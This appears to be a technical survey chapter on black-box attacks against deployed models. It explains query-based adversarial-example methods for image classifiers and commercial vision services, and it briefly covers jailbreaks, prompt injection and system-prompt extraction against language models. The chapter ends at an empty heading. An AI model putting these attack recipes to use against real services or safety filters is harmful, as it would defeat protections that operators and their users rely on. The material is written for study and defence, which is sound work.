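# Reinforcement Learning and Black-Box Optimisation as Attacks on Deployed Models

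## What an attacker of a deployed model can see and do

In a black-box attack, someone who can use a machine-learning model but cannot look inside it tries to make it fail. The attacker sends an input, looks at the answer, changes the input and tries again, usually with an algorithm choosing the changes. Researchers have run such attacks against image classifiers, malware detectors, Go programs and chatbots. This kind of access is common, since many companies let any customer use their models but keep the weights private.

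A model's weights are the numbers that determine its output. During training, an algorithm adjusts them until the output fits some data or earns a good score. At deployment, the developer puts the trained model into live use. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), separates attacks on training, such as slipping corrupted examples into the data, from attacks on the finished model. Someone attacking a finished model can vary only the inputs, because the weights are already fixed. The model under attack is called the victim, and a query is one input together with the victim's answer.

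The classic way to make a classifier fail is with an adversarial example, an input designed to cause an error, often by slightly altering an ordinary one. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two pictures of a stop sign that look identical to a person, but the classifier in the paper classified the altered one as a yield sign. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) sketch the history in *Back in Black*. Some researchers trace the problem to the spam filters of 2004, and others found it in image-recognition networks in 2013. The standard attack of 2014 required complete knowledge of the classifier, but by 2021 an attack named SurFree could fool a classifier with 500 queries or fewer and no inside knowledge.

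### Access

With white-box access the attacker has the weights, and the attack becomes nearly mechanical. Anyone with the weights can compute a gradient, which gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change increases the model's error. The 2014 attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step that way:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, c(x, y)\big)$$

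Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ is its correct label, $c(x,y)$ is a loss that grows as the model's answer moves away from $y$, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change to each pixel.

An attacker with black-box access can query the model but cannot see its weights. The attacker therefore cannot compute the gradient directly, and has to find by experiment which changes to the input improve the attack.

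Grey-box access lies between white-box and black-box access, but writers define it differently. NIST uses the term for almost any partial knowledge, such as knowing the victim's architecture but not its weights. Research on game-playing programs uses it more narrowly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the ability to run the victim's network on any input without being able to read its weights. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) keeps that definition and states explicitly that the attacker cannot take gradients through the network either. Someone who owns a copy of a Go program naturally has this kind of access and can feed it positions that no game has reached, while an ordinary opponent sees only the moves it makes in positions that come up in play.

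### Measuring an attack

An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack has to produce the wrong answer the attacker chose beforehand, which is much harder when the model has a thousand classes.

Either way the altered image has to stay close to the original, or the attacker could simply send a different picture. The usual rule is a distance bound,

$$\lVert x_{\mathrm{adv}} - x \rVert_p \le \varepsilon,$$

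where $p$ selects the way of measuring distance. With $p = \infty$ the bound applies to the pixel that changed most. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ lets every pixel move by a twentieth of the full range, which is hard to notice in a photograph. With $p = 2$ the bound applies to the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change, so a few pixels may move a lot if the rest stay put.

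The two main measures of an attack are the success rate, which is the share of attempted inputs on which it works, and the query count, usually a median or mean per input. A success rate is hard to interpret on its own because it rises with a larger $\varepsilon$, a bigger query budget or an untargeted goal. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, argue that researchers too often compare attacks in settings so easy that nearly all of them succeed. They also want comparisons to include the attacker's own computing time, because a method that uses few queries can still take a long time to compute.

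### What a classifier gives away

Classifiers differ in how much information they return. Some interfaces give a confidence score for every class. Google's Cloud Vision service returns scores for a handful of likely labels, and the number of labels varies from image to image. A photo-tagging app may show labels without scores, and a face-recognition lock only opens or stays shut. Attacks that use confidence scores are called score-based, and those that use only the final decision are called label-only or, in many papers, decision-based.

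An answer with $l$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 l$ bits, as *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) notes for a different problem, extracting weights through an interface. For a label from a classifier with 1,000 classes, that is just under 10 bits per query. In the middle of an attack the label carries far less, because most small changes to the image leave it the same, and the attacker learns almost nothing from an answer that was easy to predict. Scores move a little with every change, so an attacker who can see them knows whether the last change helped, even while the label stays the same.

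*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured the difference on one model, a standard 1,000-class ImageNet classifier that gets 78% of ordinary images right. Each attack tried to make the model output a randomly chosen wrong class without changing any pixel by more than $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

| What the victim returned | Success rate | Median queries |
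|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Hiding all but the top score made the attack take about four times as many queries. Hiding the top score as well multiplied the number of queries by more than fifty, because the attacker then had to estimate a score by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the label stayed the same. (The label-only row rests on 100 images and the others on 1,000, presumably because the label-only attack takes so many queries.) The top-score method also worked on Cloud Vision, where Ilyas and colleagues altered a photograph of skiers, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, until the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%.

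The numbers are old and later attacks need fewer queries, but the gap between label-only and full-score attacks remains. Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only attack succeeds about 20% of the time after 10,000 queries, while attacks with full scores almost always succeed. The evidence is less clear for the middle row, where the victim returns only the top few scores. Suya and colleagues found only one earlier attack designed for this case. They adapted a strong score-based attack to it, and the adapted attack usually did worse than a label-only attack that ignored the scores. Extra feedback therefore makes an attack more efficient only when someone has worked out how to use it. A defender who measures safety with today's top-score attacks will probably overestimate it, because those attacks are still immature.

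### Moves

In a game, the attacker's feedback is the other player's moves. A Go program answers each position with one of at most 362 moves (361 points on the board, plus passing), so by the same counting argument each move carries at most 8.5 bits. The result adds one more bit, but only when the game ends. Grey-box access gives the attacker much more information, because the attacker can see the probability that the victim's network assigns to every possible move, which is equivalent to seeing all the class scores of a classifier.

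In Wang and colleagues' attack on Go programs, the attacker may only place stones or pass, so the rules of Go replace the distance bound $\varepsilon$. Success is the win rate against the victim. Wang and colleagues also measure the computing power that the attacker uses for training and play, because an attacker could otherwise win by using more of it to train a better Go program, which would reveal no particular weakness in the victim.

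### Text

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, returns generated text, and attacks on it take two main forms. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt that gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, to divert the agent from its user's task, and the user is usually the victim. NIST traces many of these weaknesses to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, so the model has no reliable way to tell which text it should obey and which it should only read.

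Text has no single correct label, so a judge, which is a model or rule, scores the reply to determine whether an attack worked. A reported success rate is only as reliable as the judge's scores.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, divide black-box access to language models in two. In one setting the attacker also receives the model's numerical scores for possible next words or word fragments (the logits); in the other, only the finished text. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to put a price on the difference. They estimate the mutual information $I$, in bits, between one reply and the thing the attacker wants to find out, for instance whether the attack is succeeding. They then argue that pushing the chance of failure below $\delta$ takes a number of queries

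$$N \approx \frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{I}.$$

For a 5% chance of failure, the numerator is about 4.3, so the formula gives about 43 queries if each reply leaks a tenth of a bit and 430 if each leaks a hundredth of a bit.

Experiments on seven language models tested how the number of queries an attack needs depends on how much information each reply leaks. The attacks aimed to jailbreak the model, extract its hidden instructions or recover text it had supposedly unlearned. Attackers who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries. Those who could see logits needed about a hundred, and those who could see a record of the model's reasoning needed a few dozen. For attacks that adjusted each query to earlier replies, doubling the information leaked per query halved the number of queries needed, almost exactly as predicted. For attacks that repeatedly reworded the same request, this relation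 disappeared, which makes sense because such attacks don't use the replies.

Kaneko and Baldwin present the formula as a strict minimum, which cannot be right. If a reply revealed a yes-or-no secret outright, it would leak one bit, and the attacker would learn the secret from a single query with no chance of error. The formula gives a minimum of more than four queries for this case. The experiments still support it as a rule for how the number of queries needed scales with leakage.

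### Attacking a substitute

An attacker can also do most of the work on another model. Transfer is the success of an attack against a model it was not developed on, and it happens because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes. Papernot and colleagues turned this into a procedure that needs nothing from the victim except labels:

1. Collect a few inputs of the right general type and ask the victim to label them.
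2. Train a substitute model on those labels.
3. Alter each input slightly in the direction to which the substitute's answer is most sensitive, and have the victim label the new inputs too.
4. Repeat from the second step, doubling the collection each time.
5. Compute adversarial examples on the substitute, with full white-box access, and send them to the victim.

The third step matters, because the substitute failed to learn when Papernot and colleagues chose the extra inputs by adding random noise. Their target was a digit recogniser with about 95% accuracy, trained and hosted by the company MetaMind. Starting from 150 standard test images, they got it to misclassify 84.24% of their adversarial examples at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a large and visible change. Starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, they still reached 78.72%, even though that substitute classified only 67%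 of ordinary digits correctly. In a follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) needed only 800 queries to reach misclassification rates of 96.19% on a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google.

Those were untargeted attacks on models for simple tasks. Targeted examples transfer much less reliably. Ilyas and colleagues cite an attack on the commercial service Clarifai in which only 18% of them transferred. Substitutes may be most useful as a first step before a query-based attack. Suya and colleagues first tried examples computed on four substitute models, then ran a standard score-based attack only on the images whose examples failed to transfer. This reduced the average number of queries from 2,317 to 117, and the success rate stayed at 100%.

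### Reinforcement learning

The attacks described so far search for one good input. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, can produce an attacker that has learned how to search. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Its policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that maps observations to actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a game of Go. Over many episodes, the training algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward.

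The mathematical model underneath is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of arriving in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the history before that adds nothing. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total

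$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

An attack on a classifier fits the MDP framework fairly naturally. The state is the altered image so far plus the victim's latest output, the action is the next alteration, and the reward is the drop in the victim's score for the correct class. The episode ends when the label flips or the query budget runs out. If the victim returns only labels, the reward is zero until the last step, so the attacker faces the same shortage of feedback as in the ImageNet experiment. In a game, the environment includes another player, but if that player is a victim with fixed weights, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment and the problem is still an ordinary MDP.

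Two training algorithms come up often. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, while limiting how far each update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), common for language models, samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one against the group's average.

An attacker can use reinforcement learning to find attacks, and the victim may itself have been trained with it. Nasr and colleagues trained a language model with GRPO to propose attack prompts, rewarding it according to the victim's behaviour. KataGo, the Go program that Wang and colleagues attacked, learned by reinforcement while playing against itself. Many chatbots are also trained by reinforcement, in a final stage with rewards based on human preferences. Neither use requires the other. Ilyas and colleagues attacked an ordinary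 image classifier without training an attack policy, while Wang and colleagues trained a policy to attack KataGo. A victim trained by self-play should be the hardest to attack because, as Wang and colleagues point out, self-play tends to find the easy exploits during training and teach the program to answer them.

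## Optimising an input from scores or labels alone

An attacker who can only query a classifier cannot compute the gradient of its error, but can measure it by repeatedly changing the image slightly and recording how the score changes. An image contains hundreds of thousands of numbers, so measuring the full gradient takes hundreds of thousands of queries. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers reduced the number of queries needed for a whole attack from millions to thousands, and in favourable conditions to two or three, mainly by finding smaller sets of changes to try.

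The attacker first needs a single number to improve. For an untargeted attack, a common choice is the margin

$$L(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x),$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the score that the classifier returns for class $k$, and $y$ is the correct class. The margin is positive while the classifier is right and turns negative as soon as another class takes the lead. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the lead of the best other class over the target class. Write $F(x)$ for the attacker's objective, which can be minus the margin or any other number that grows as the attack gets closer to success.

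### One pixel at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, measured the gradient in the most direct way. (The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which means optimising a function from its values alone, without derivatives.) They raised one number in the image by a tiny amount $h$ and queried the classifier, then lowered it by the same amount and queried again. The difference gives the slope for that number:

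$$\hat g_i = \frac{F(x + h e_i) - F(x - h e_i)}{2h}.$$

Here $e_i$ is a vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and $h$ was 0.0001. An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, about forty times $h$, so the method with this $h$ needs an interface that accepts unrounded numbers.

Measuring the slope for each number in the input takes two queries. Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, so a single gradient covers 268,203 numbers and requires 536,406 queries. An attack may need hundreds of gradient steps, so Chen and colleagues measured only part of the gradient at each step. They picked 128 numbers at random, measured their slopes, updated those numbers and then picked another 128.

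Even this was too slow for large images, so they also reduced the number of values to search. They altered a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 numbers) and enlarged it to full size before adding it to the image. When progress stalled, they moved to a finer pattern, then concentrated their measurements on the regions where the changes so far had been largest.

On 150 ImageNet images, the untargeted attack succeeded 88.9% of the time within 1,500 rounds, or 192,000 slopes at two queries each (384,000 queries). A white-box attack on the same task always succeeded, with changes about a third as large. Chen and colleagues tried the targeted attack on one hard case, a photograph that the classifier labelled "bagel" with 97.0% confidence and gave a 0.0006% chance of being a grand piano. They got the label "grand piano" after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries. When they searched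 the fine pattern from the start, the attack had not succeeded after 20,000 rounds.

ZOO still improved on earlier attacks. Its targeted attacks on handwritten digits succeeded 98.9% of the time, compared with 26.74% for the better of two attacks that used a substitute model. ZOO queries the victim model directly, so its attacks don't lose effectiveness in transfer from a substitute. The remaining problem was the number of queries.

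### Many pixels at once

ZOO uses two queries to estimate the slope for just one of the input's 268,203 numbers. If the attacker instead changes all the numbers at once, in a random pattern, two queries can estimate the slope in the direction of that combined change. Ilyas and colleagues built their attacks on this idea, using natural evolution strategies (NES).

The derivation starts by replacing the image $x$ with a cloud of noisy images around it. Let $p_x(z)$ be the density of a normal distribution centred on $x$ with spread $\sigma$ in every coordinate. The attacker tries to raise the average of $F$ over the cloud:

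$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_x}[F(z)] = \int F(z)\, p_x(z)\, dz.$$

The centre $x$ appears only in the density, so the gradient does not touch $F$:

$$\nabla_x J(x) = \int F(z)\, \nabla_x p_x(z)\, dz.$$

This helps, because the attacker cannot differentiate $F$ but knows $p_x$ completely. The integral is not yet an average over samples, though, so queries cannot estimate it. The log-derivative identity fixes that. By the chain rule $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, and therefore

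$$\nabla_x p_x(z) = p_x(z)\, \nabla_x \log p_x(z).$$

Substituting this gives

$$\nabla_x J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_x}\big[F(z)\, \nabla_x \log p_x(z)\big].$$

Now the attacker can draw noisy images, query each one and average. For the normal distribution, $\nabla_x \log p_x(z) = (z - x)/\sigma^2$. Writing $z = x + \sigma u$, where $u$ is standard normal noise, turns the formula into

$$\nabla_x J(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}\big[F(x + \sigma u)\, u\big].$$

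In words: add noise, see how good the result is, and weight the noise by the answer.

Used like this, the estimate is very erratic. If $F$ were 0.9 everywhere, the true gradient would be zero, but a single sample would give $0.9\,u/\sigma$, a large vector pointing nowhere useful. So Ilyas and colleagues queried every noise pattern in both signs:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[F(x + \sigma u_i) - F(x - \sigma u_i)\big]\, u_i.$$

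Anything constant in $F$ cancels in the difference. Each term is the measured slope along $u_i$, multiplied by $u_i$ itself.

An example with an input of two numbers instead of 268,203 shows the arithmetic. The objective is $F = 3x_1 - x_2$, whose gradient is $(3, -1)$ everywhere. The attack starts at $x = (0, 0)$ with $\sigma = 0.1$ and queries the directions $(1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$, each with both signs.

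| Direction $u$ | $F(x + 0.1u)$ | $F(x - 0.1u)$ | Difference divided by 0.2 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, -1)$ | 0.4 | −0.4 | 4 | $(4, -4)$ |
| $(1, 1)$ | 0.2 | −0.2 | 2 | $(2, 2)$ |

Averaging $(4,-4)$ and $(2,2)$ gives the true gradient, $(3,-1)$, after four queries. The estimate is exact because $F$ is linear and the two directions are perpendicular and of the right length. Random directions give the true gradient only on average. ZOO would also need four queries here, so NES saves no queries when the input has only two numbers.

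Neither estimate in the table is correct alone, but a small step along either one raises $F$. For a linear function, this always holds unless the slope along the chosen direction is zero, because a negative slope reverses an estimate that would otherwise point the wrong way. An attacker can therefore save work by taking a step after trying a few directions instead of trying all 268,203 first.

Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per step to test 25 directions in both signs. An estimate from so few directions is almost at right angles to the true gradient, with the cosine of the angle typically about $\sqrt{25/268{,}203}$, or 0.01. They kept only the sign of each entry in the estimate, moved each pixel value by 0.01 in that direction, and clipped the result to stay within $\varepsilon$ of the original. Over many steps, the small correct component adds up while the random errors largely cancel.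 Their targeted attack took a median of 11,550 queries, or about 230 steps. ZOO's method would need the same number of queries to measure about 2% of the entries in one gradient.

### The same identity in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has the same problem, since the agent receives rewards but cannot differentiate through the environment that produces them. The policy gradient, the standard solution, uses the same identity.

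Let $\pi_\phi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, where $\phi$ stands for the weights of the policy network. Let $\tau$ be the record of one episode and $R(\tau)$ its total reward. The log-derivative identity gives

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\, \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(\tau)\big].$$

The probability of an episode is a product of the starting probability, the policy's choices and the environment's responses:

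$$p_\phi(\tau) = p(s_0) \prod_t \pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms contain $\phi$. The rest have zero gradient, which leaves

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

In an attack, the victim is part of $P$, which no longer appears in the formula, so the attacker doesn't need the victim's gradient or any description of it. The attacker only needs to run episodes and record the rewards. PPO and GRPO both start from this formula and add ways to make its gradient estimates less noisy.

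NES adjusts the pixels of one image, which form the centre of the cloud, and the attacker has to start again for the next image. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of a policy, which the attacker can reuse on other images, so the queries used for training may help with many later attacks. Ilyas and colleagues took their version of NES from a 2017 paper by Tim Salimans and three co-authors, which proposed evolution strategies as an alternative to reinforcement learning.

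### Searching without a gradient

An attacker can also do without a gradient estimate. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) reasoned that if the boundary between two classes is very near the input, the exact direction of a step hardly matters. Their method, SimBA, fits in under 20 lines of code. The attacker picks a random direction from a fixed set, adds a small step along it to the input and queries the model. If the probability of the correct class falls, the attacker keeps the step. If not, the attacker tries the opposite step, and discards the direction if that fails too.

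All the directions in the set are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, and the attacker never uses one twice. No step can therefore cancel an earlier one, and Pythagoras's theorem limits the total change $\delta$ after $T$ steps of size $\varepsilon$:

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t^2 \le T\varepsilon^2, \qquad \alpha_t \in \{-\varepsilon, 0, \varepsilon\}.$$

With the step size of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues used, 400 accepted steps give a change of Euclidean length 4.

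The simplest set of directions changes one colour of one pixel at a time. Guo and colleagues also tried wave patterns that spread over the whole image, keeping only the low-frequency ones. In a test on one ImageNet image, 98% of the wave patterns lowered the correct class's probability when either added or subtracted, against 73% of the single-pixel changes. The waves reduced the median number of queries from 944 to 582 for an untargeted attack, and from 7,038 to 4,854 for a targeted one. But the smaller set does not always contain a solution. In the targeted test, the wave version still failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on all of them.

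Guo and colleagues also compared SimBA with the NES attack, but their untargeted comparison looks unreliable. With default settings, NES averaged 28,174 queries and succeeded 85.4% of the time on untargeted attacks, but averaged only 20,614 queries and succeeded 98.7% of the time on targeted ones. Untargeted attacks can't really be harder, because any image that gets the chosen wrong label also counts as an untargeted success. The untargeted result probably reflects poor settings more than a weakness of NES. The targeted comparison is fairer, and in it SimBA's single-pixel version averaged 7,899 queries, a bit over a third of the NES figure.

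Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, improved on this by choosing changes to suit the way image classifiers work. The attacker begins by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with a random colour shift, because such stripes upset many image networks. Each later step goes as follows:

1. Pick a square at a random place in the image. The squares start at about 5% of the image's area and shrink on a fixed schedule.
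2. For each of the three colours, choose at random whether to shift the whole square up or down, and shift it as far as $\varepsilon$ allows.
3. Query the classifier, and keep the change if the margin has fallen.

Changing pixels by the maximum allowed amount makes sense because successful changes usually reach that limit anyway. The squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layer applies small filters to every patch of the image. A square contains more whole patches than any other shape of the same area, so it can change the filters' outputs as much as possible in the largest number of places. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this by comparing squares with the same number of changes scattered over random pixels. The attack took 401 queries on average with scattered pixels, each given an independent sign, 153 with squares whose pixels had independent signs, and 73 with squares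 of uniform colour shift.

They then ran the attack, untargeted and with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, on three ImageNet classifiers.

| Classifier | Average queries | Median queries | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 197 | 24 | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 73 | 11 | 0.0% |
| VGG-16 | 31 | 1 | 0.0% |

A median of 1 means the opening stripes alone were enough for at least half the images on VGG-16. The best earlier attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times as many queries on average.

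The theory behind the method is weaker than its results. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that random search of this kind eventually reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, but the proof covers only the version with independent signs, which took 153 queries. The proof fails for uniform squares because they can't produce some patterns, though attacks evidently succeed without those patterns. For instance, a uniform two-by-two square has no overlap with a one-pixel checkerboard, since the positive and negative parts cancel.

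Random search can outperform white-box gradient attacks when a defence causes gradient masking, which means it makes the classifier's gradient useless but leaves the classifier as fragile as before. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a digit classifier trained to resist small changes to each pixel, but limited the Euclidean length of the whole change to 2.5 instead. A white-box gradient attack with 100 restarts reduced the classifier's accuracy to 36.0%, while one run of Square Attack, limited to 10,000 queries per image, reduced it to 2.4%. Someone who tests a model only with gradient attacks could easily mistake a masked gradient for robustness.

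### When the victim returns only a label

None of these attacks works directly on a classifier that returns only a label, because nearly every slope the attacker measures is zero. The label is informative only at the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where one label changes to another. So label-only attacks usually start from an image that already has the wrong label and move it closer to the original.

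Ilyas and colleagues kept NES but built its score from labels, by counting how many of 50 noisy copies of the image still got the target label. When the image is well inside the target class, all 50 do. Near the boundary, some copies fall on the other side, so the count changes gradually as the image moves, and NES can estimate a gradient from it.

The attack begins with a picture of the target class, because if it began with the original photograph, no copy would get the target label and the count would be zero in every direction. The attacker then alternates between moving the picture closer to the original until the target label is about to disappear and using NES to strengthen that label again. Ilyas and colleagues used the same alternation when the classifier returned its top label with a score, because there too the attacker sees the target's score only when the target ranks first.

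In the ImageNet experiment, the attack needed more than 50 times as many queries when the top score was hidden, almost entirely because it used 50 queries to estimate each score from labels. To use fewer queries, a label-only attack had to work without estimating the score.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, found a way to do so, the Boundary Attack. For an untargeted attack they started from random noise that the classifier mislabelled, and for a targeted attack from any image of the target class. They then repeated these steps:

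1. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original image the same.
2. If the label is still wrong, take a smaller step towards the original.
3. If the label is still wrong after that, keep the new image. Otherwise go back.

The image thus wanders along the decision boundary and gradually gets closer to the original. The attack adjusts its step size as it runs. Over a short enough distance the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of all sideways steps should leave the image misclassified. If far fewer do, the boundary curves noticeably over the length of a step, and the attack shortens its steps.

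The Boundary Attack's changes to images were about as small as those of white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, its median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini–Wagner attack, both of which use gradients. But the Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image to converge, while DeepFool needed 7 forward passes and 37 gradients. An attacker who only wants a change that people will overlook can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, the picture clearly looked like a cat after about 10,000 queries, and the classifier still labelled it a Dalmatian.

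Every rejected step in the Boundary Attack costs a query and achieves nothing. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, saw that the rejections are informative, because they show on which side of the image the boundary lies. Each round of their attack has three parts. The attacker first finds the boundary by binary search, testing the midpoint between the current image and the original and halving the gap each time. At the boundary, the attacker sends a batch of slightly altered copies (100 at first, and more in later rounds) and combines the answers into a direction:

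$$\hat v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\, u_b.$$

Here $u_b$ is a random direction of length 1, $\delta$ is a small step, and $\phi$ is $+1$ if the copy has the wrong label the attacker wants and $-1$ if not. The attacker then moves the image along $\hat v$, away from the boundary, shortening the step until the label stays wrong. The next binary search ends at a boundary point that is usually closer to the original.

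The formula is the NES estimate with a yes-or-no answer in place of the score. In the earlier example, suppose that $(0,0)$ lies on the boundary and the attack succeeds wherever $3x_1 - x_2$ is positive. The four queries along $\pm(1,-1)$ and $\pm(1,1)$ now return only signs, and their average is $(1, 0)$, about 18 degrees away from the true gradient $(3,-1)$. The estimate is off because labels count the two directions equally, whereas scores would show that the slope along $(1,-1)$ is twice as steep as the slope along $(1,1)$. Querying more directions makes up for this lost information, and Chen, Jordan and Wainwright proved that at the boundary, as $\delta$ shrinks, the expected estimate points exactly along the gradient.

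This works only very near the boundary. Elsewhere, all the copies get the same label and the labels give no information about direction, so every round begins with a binary search for the boundary.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared the two attacks on 100 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 classifier. The table gives the median, across images, of the largest change to any pixel value, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1.

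| Queries per image | Untargeted, Boundary Attack | Untargeted, HopSkipJump | Targeted, Boundary Attack | Targeted, HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.262 | 0.057 | 0.615 | 0.329 |
| 5,000 | 0.234 | 0.017 | 0.596 | 0.219 |
| 20,000 | 0.030 | 0.007 | 0.326 | 0.091 |

HopSkipJump's median change to the input is nearly down to the usual limit of 0.05 after 1,000 queries if any wrong label will do, but is still almost twice the limit after 20,000 if the attacker chooses the label. One reason is that an untargeted attack can cross into whichever of the 999 wrong classes is near, while the chosen class may be far away. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suggest that their targeted attack can also get stuck at a large distance because it starts from an arbitrary picture of the target class, which may be a bad starting point.

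### Searching over other models

The largest drop in query counts came from returning to substitute models. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) collected 20 public ImageNet classifiers and gave each one a weight. They had full access to all 20, so they could use ordinary gradients to compute an image that fooled the weighted group, then send it to the victim. If it failed, they tried raising and lowering one model's weight, computed a new image for each change, queried the victim with both images and kept the better one before moving on to the next weight.

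This is ZOO's coordinate search over 20 weights instead of 268,203 pixel values. The weights are also a much better space to search, because every candidate already fools a group of classifiers that resemble the victim. Cai and colleagues ran targeted attacks on three victims, with a maximum change of 16/255 (about 0.063). The attacks succeeded on 95.9% of images against VGG-19, with an average of 3.0 queries, and on more than 99% against DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50, with an average of 1.8 queries for each model.

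With so few queries, most of the attack's success comes from transfer, and the search adds the rest. Against VGG-19, the first image, made with equal weights, succeeded 54% of the time. Adjusting the weights raised that to 96% within 50 queries. The attacker does the computing instead, which took about 18 seconds per candidate image on one graphics card.

The test conditions also favoured the method. The 20 models included two close relatives of VGG-19, two of DenseNet-121 and one of ResNeXt-50, and all of them were trained on the same ImageNet images as the victims. An attacker who faces an unfamiliar design trained on private data should expect worse results. Cai and colleagues found some evidence of this when they attacked classifiers that returned only labels. They ran the search against VGG-19 as a stand-in, saved the sequence of images it produced and tried them one by one on each real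 victim. Nearly all the attacks succeeded except those on a large vision transformer, where the success rate started at 18% and reached only 63%. The transformer's architecture differs from that of most of the 20 models.

### Commercial image services

Researchers have also tried these methods on services whose models they knew almost nothing about. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on two Clarifai models, one that recognises more than 500 brands and another that recognises more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but the researchers gave the attack only the name of the top match. The attack succeeded if the model named another brand or person, or nobody. It fooled both models, though they were harder to fool than the research classifiers. A few images needed changes as small as those on ImageNet, with a mean squared size around 10⁻⁷, but most needed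 between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², enough to leave faint noise in some of the pictures. The researchers published examples but no success rate or query count for Clarifai.

Google Cloud Vision has been a more popular target, and three of the attacks described above have results on it.

| Attack | What counted as success | Images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | "Dog" becomes the top label | 1 | Succeeded |
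| Guo and colleagues, 2019 | The original top three labels disappear | 50 | 70% within 5,000 queries |
| Cai and colleagues, 2022 | The top label changes to any other | 100 | 91%, with 2.9 queries on average |

The goals became easier from the top of the table to the bottom, which may partly explain why the service appears to have become very easy to fool within four years. Ilyas and colleagues had to make the service label a photograph of skiers as "dog", one chosen label among several thousand that were not publicly listed. For the altered image, the service still returned "snow" at 84% and "winter" at 67%, below "dog". They reported no query count.

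Cai and colleagues counted any change at the top of the label list as a success. Google's labels overlap a lot. For the altered image of skiers, the second label after "dog" was "dog like mammal", at 87%. An attack that only made two such neighbours swap places would succeed under this rule, but not under the rule that Guo and colleagues used, which required an attack to remove all three leading labels. One of their successful attacks changed the labels for a picture of camera equipment to "weapon" and "gun", both at 94%. The figure of 2.9 queries is therefore good evidence that images computed on public models can change the labels from a commercial one, but it doesn't measure how many queries an attacker would need to make the service return a label of the attacker's choice.

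The fairest comparison is with TREMBA, an earlier attack that also used substitute models. Its reported figure was 8 queries per image on the same service, with the same rule for success and the same limit of 12/255 on the change to each pixel value. The surrogate search reduced the number of queries by a little under two thirds.

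## Training a policy that attacks many inputs

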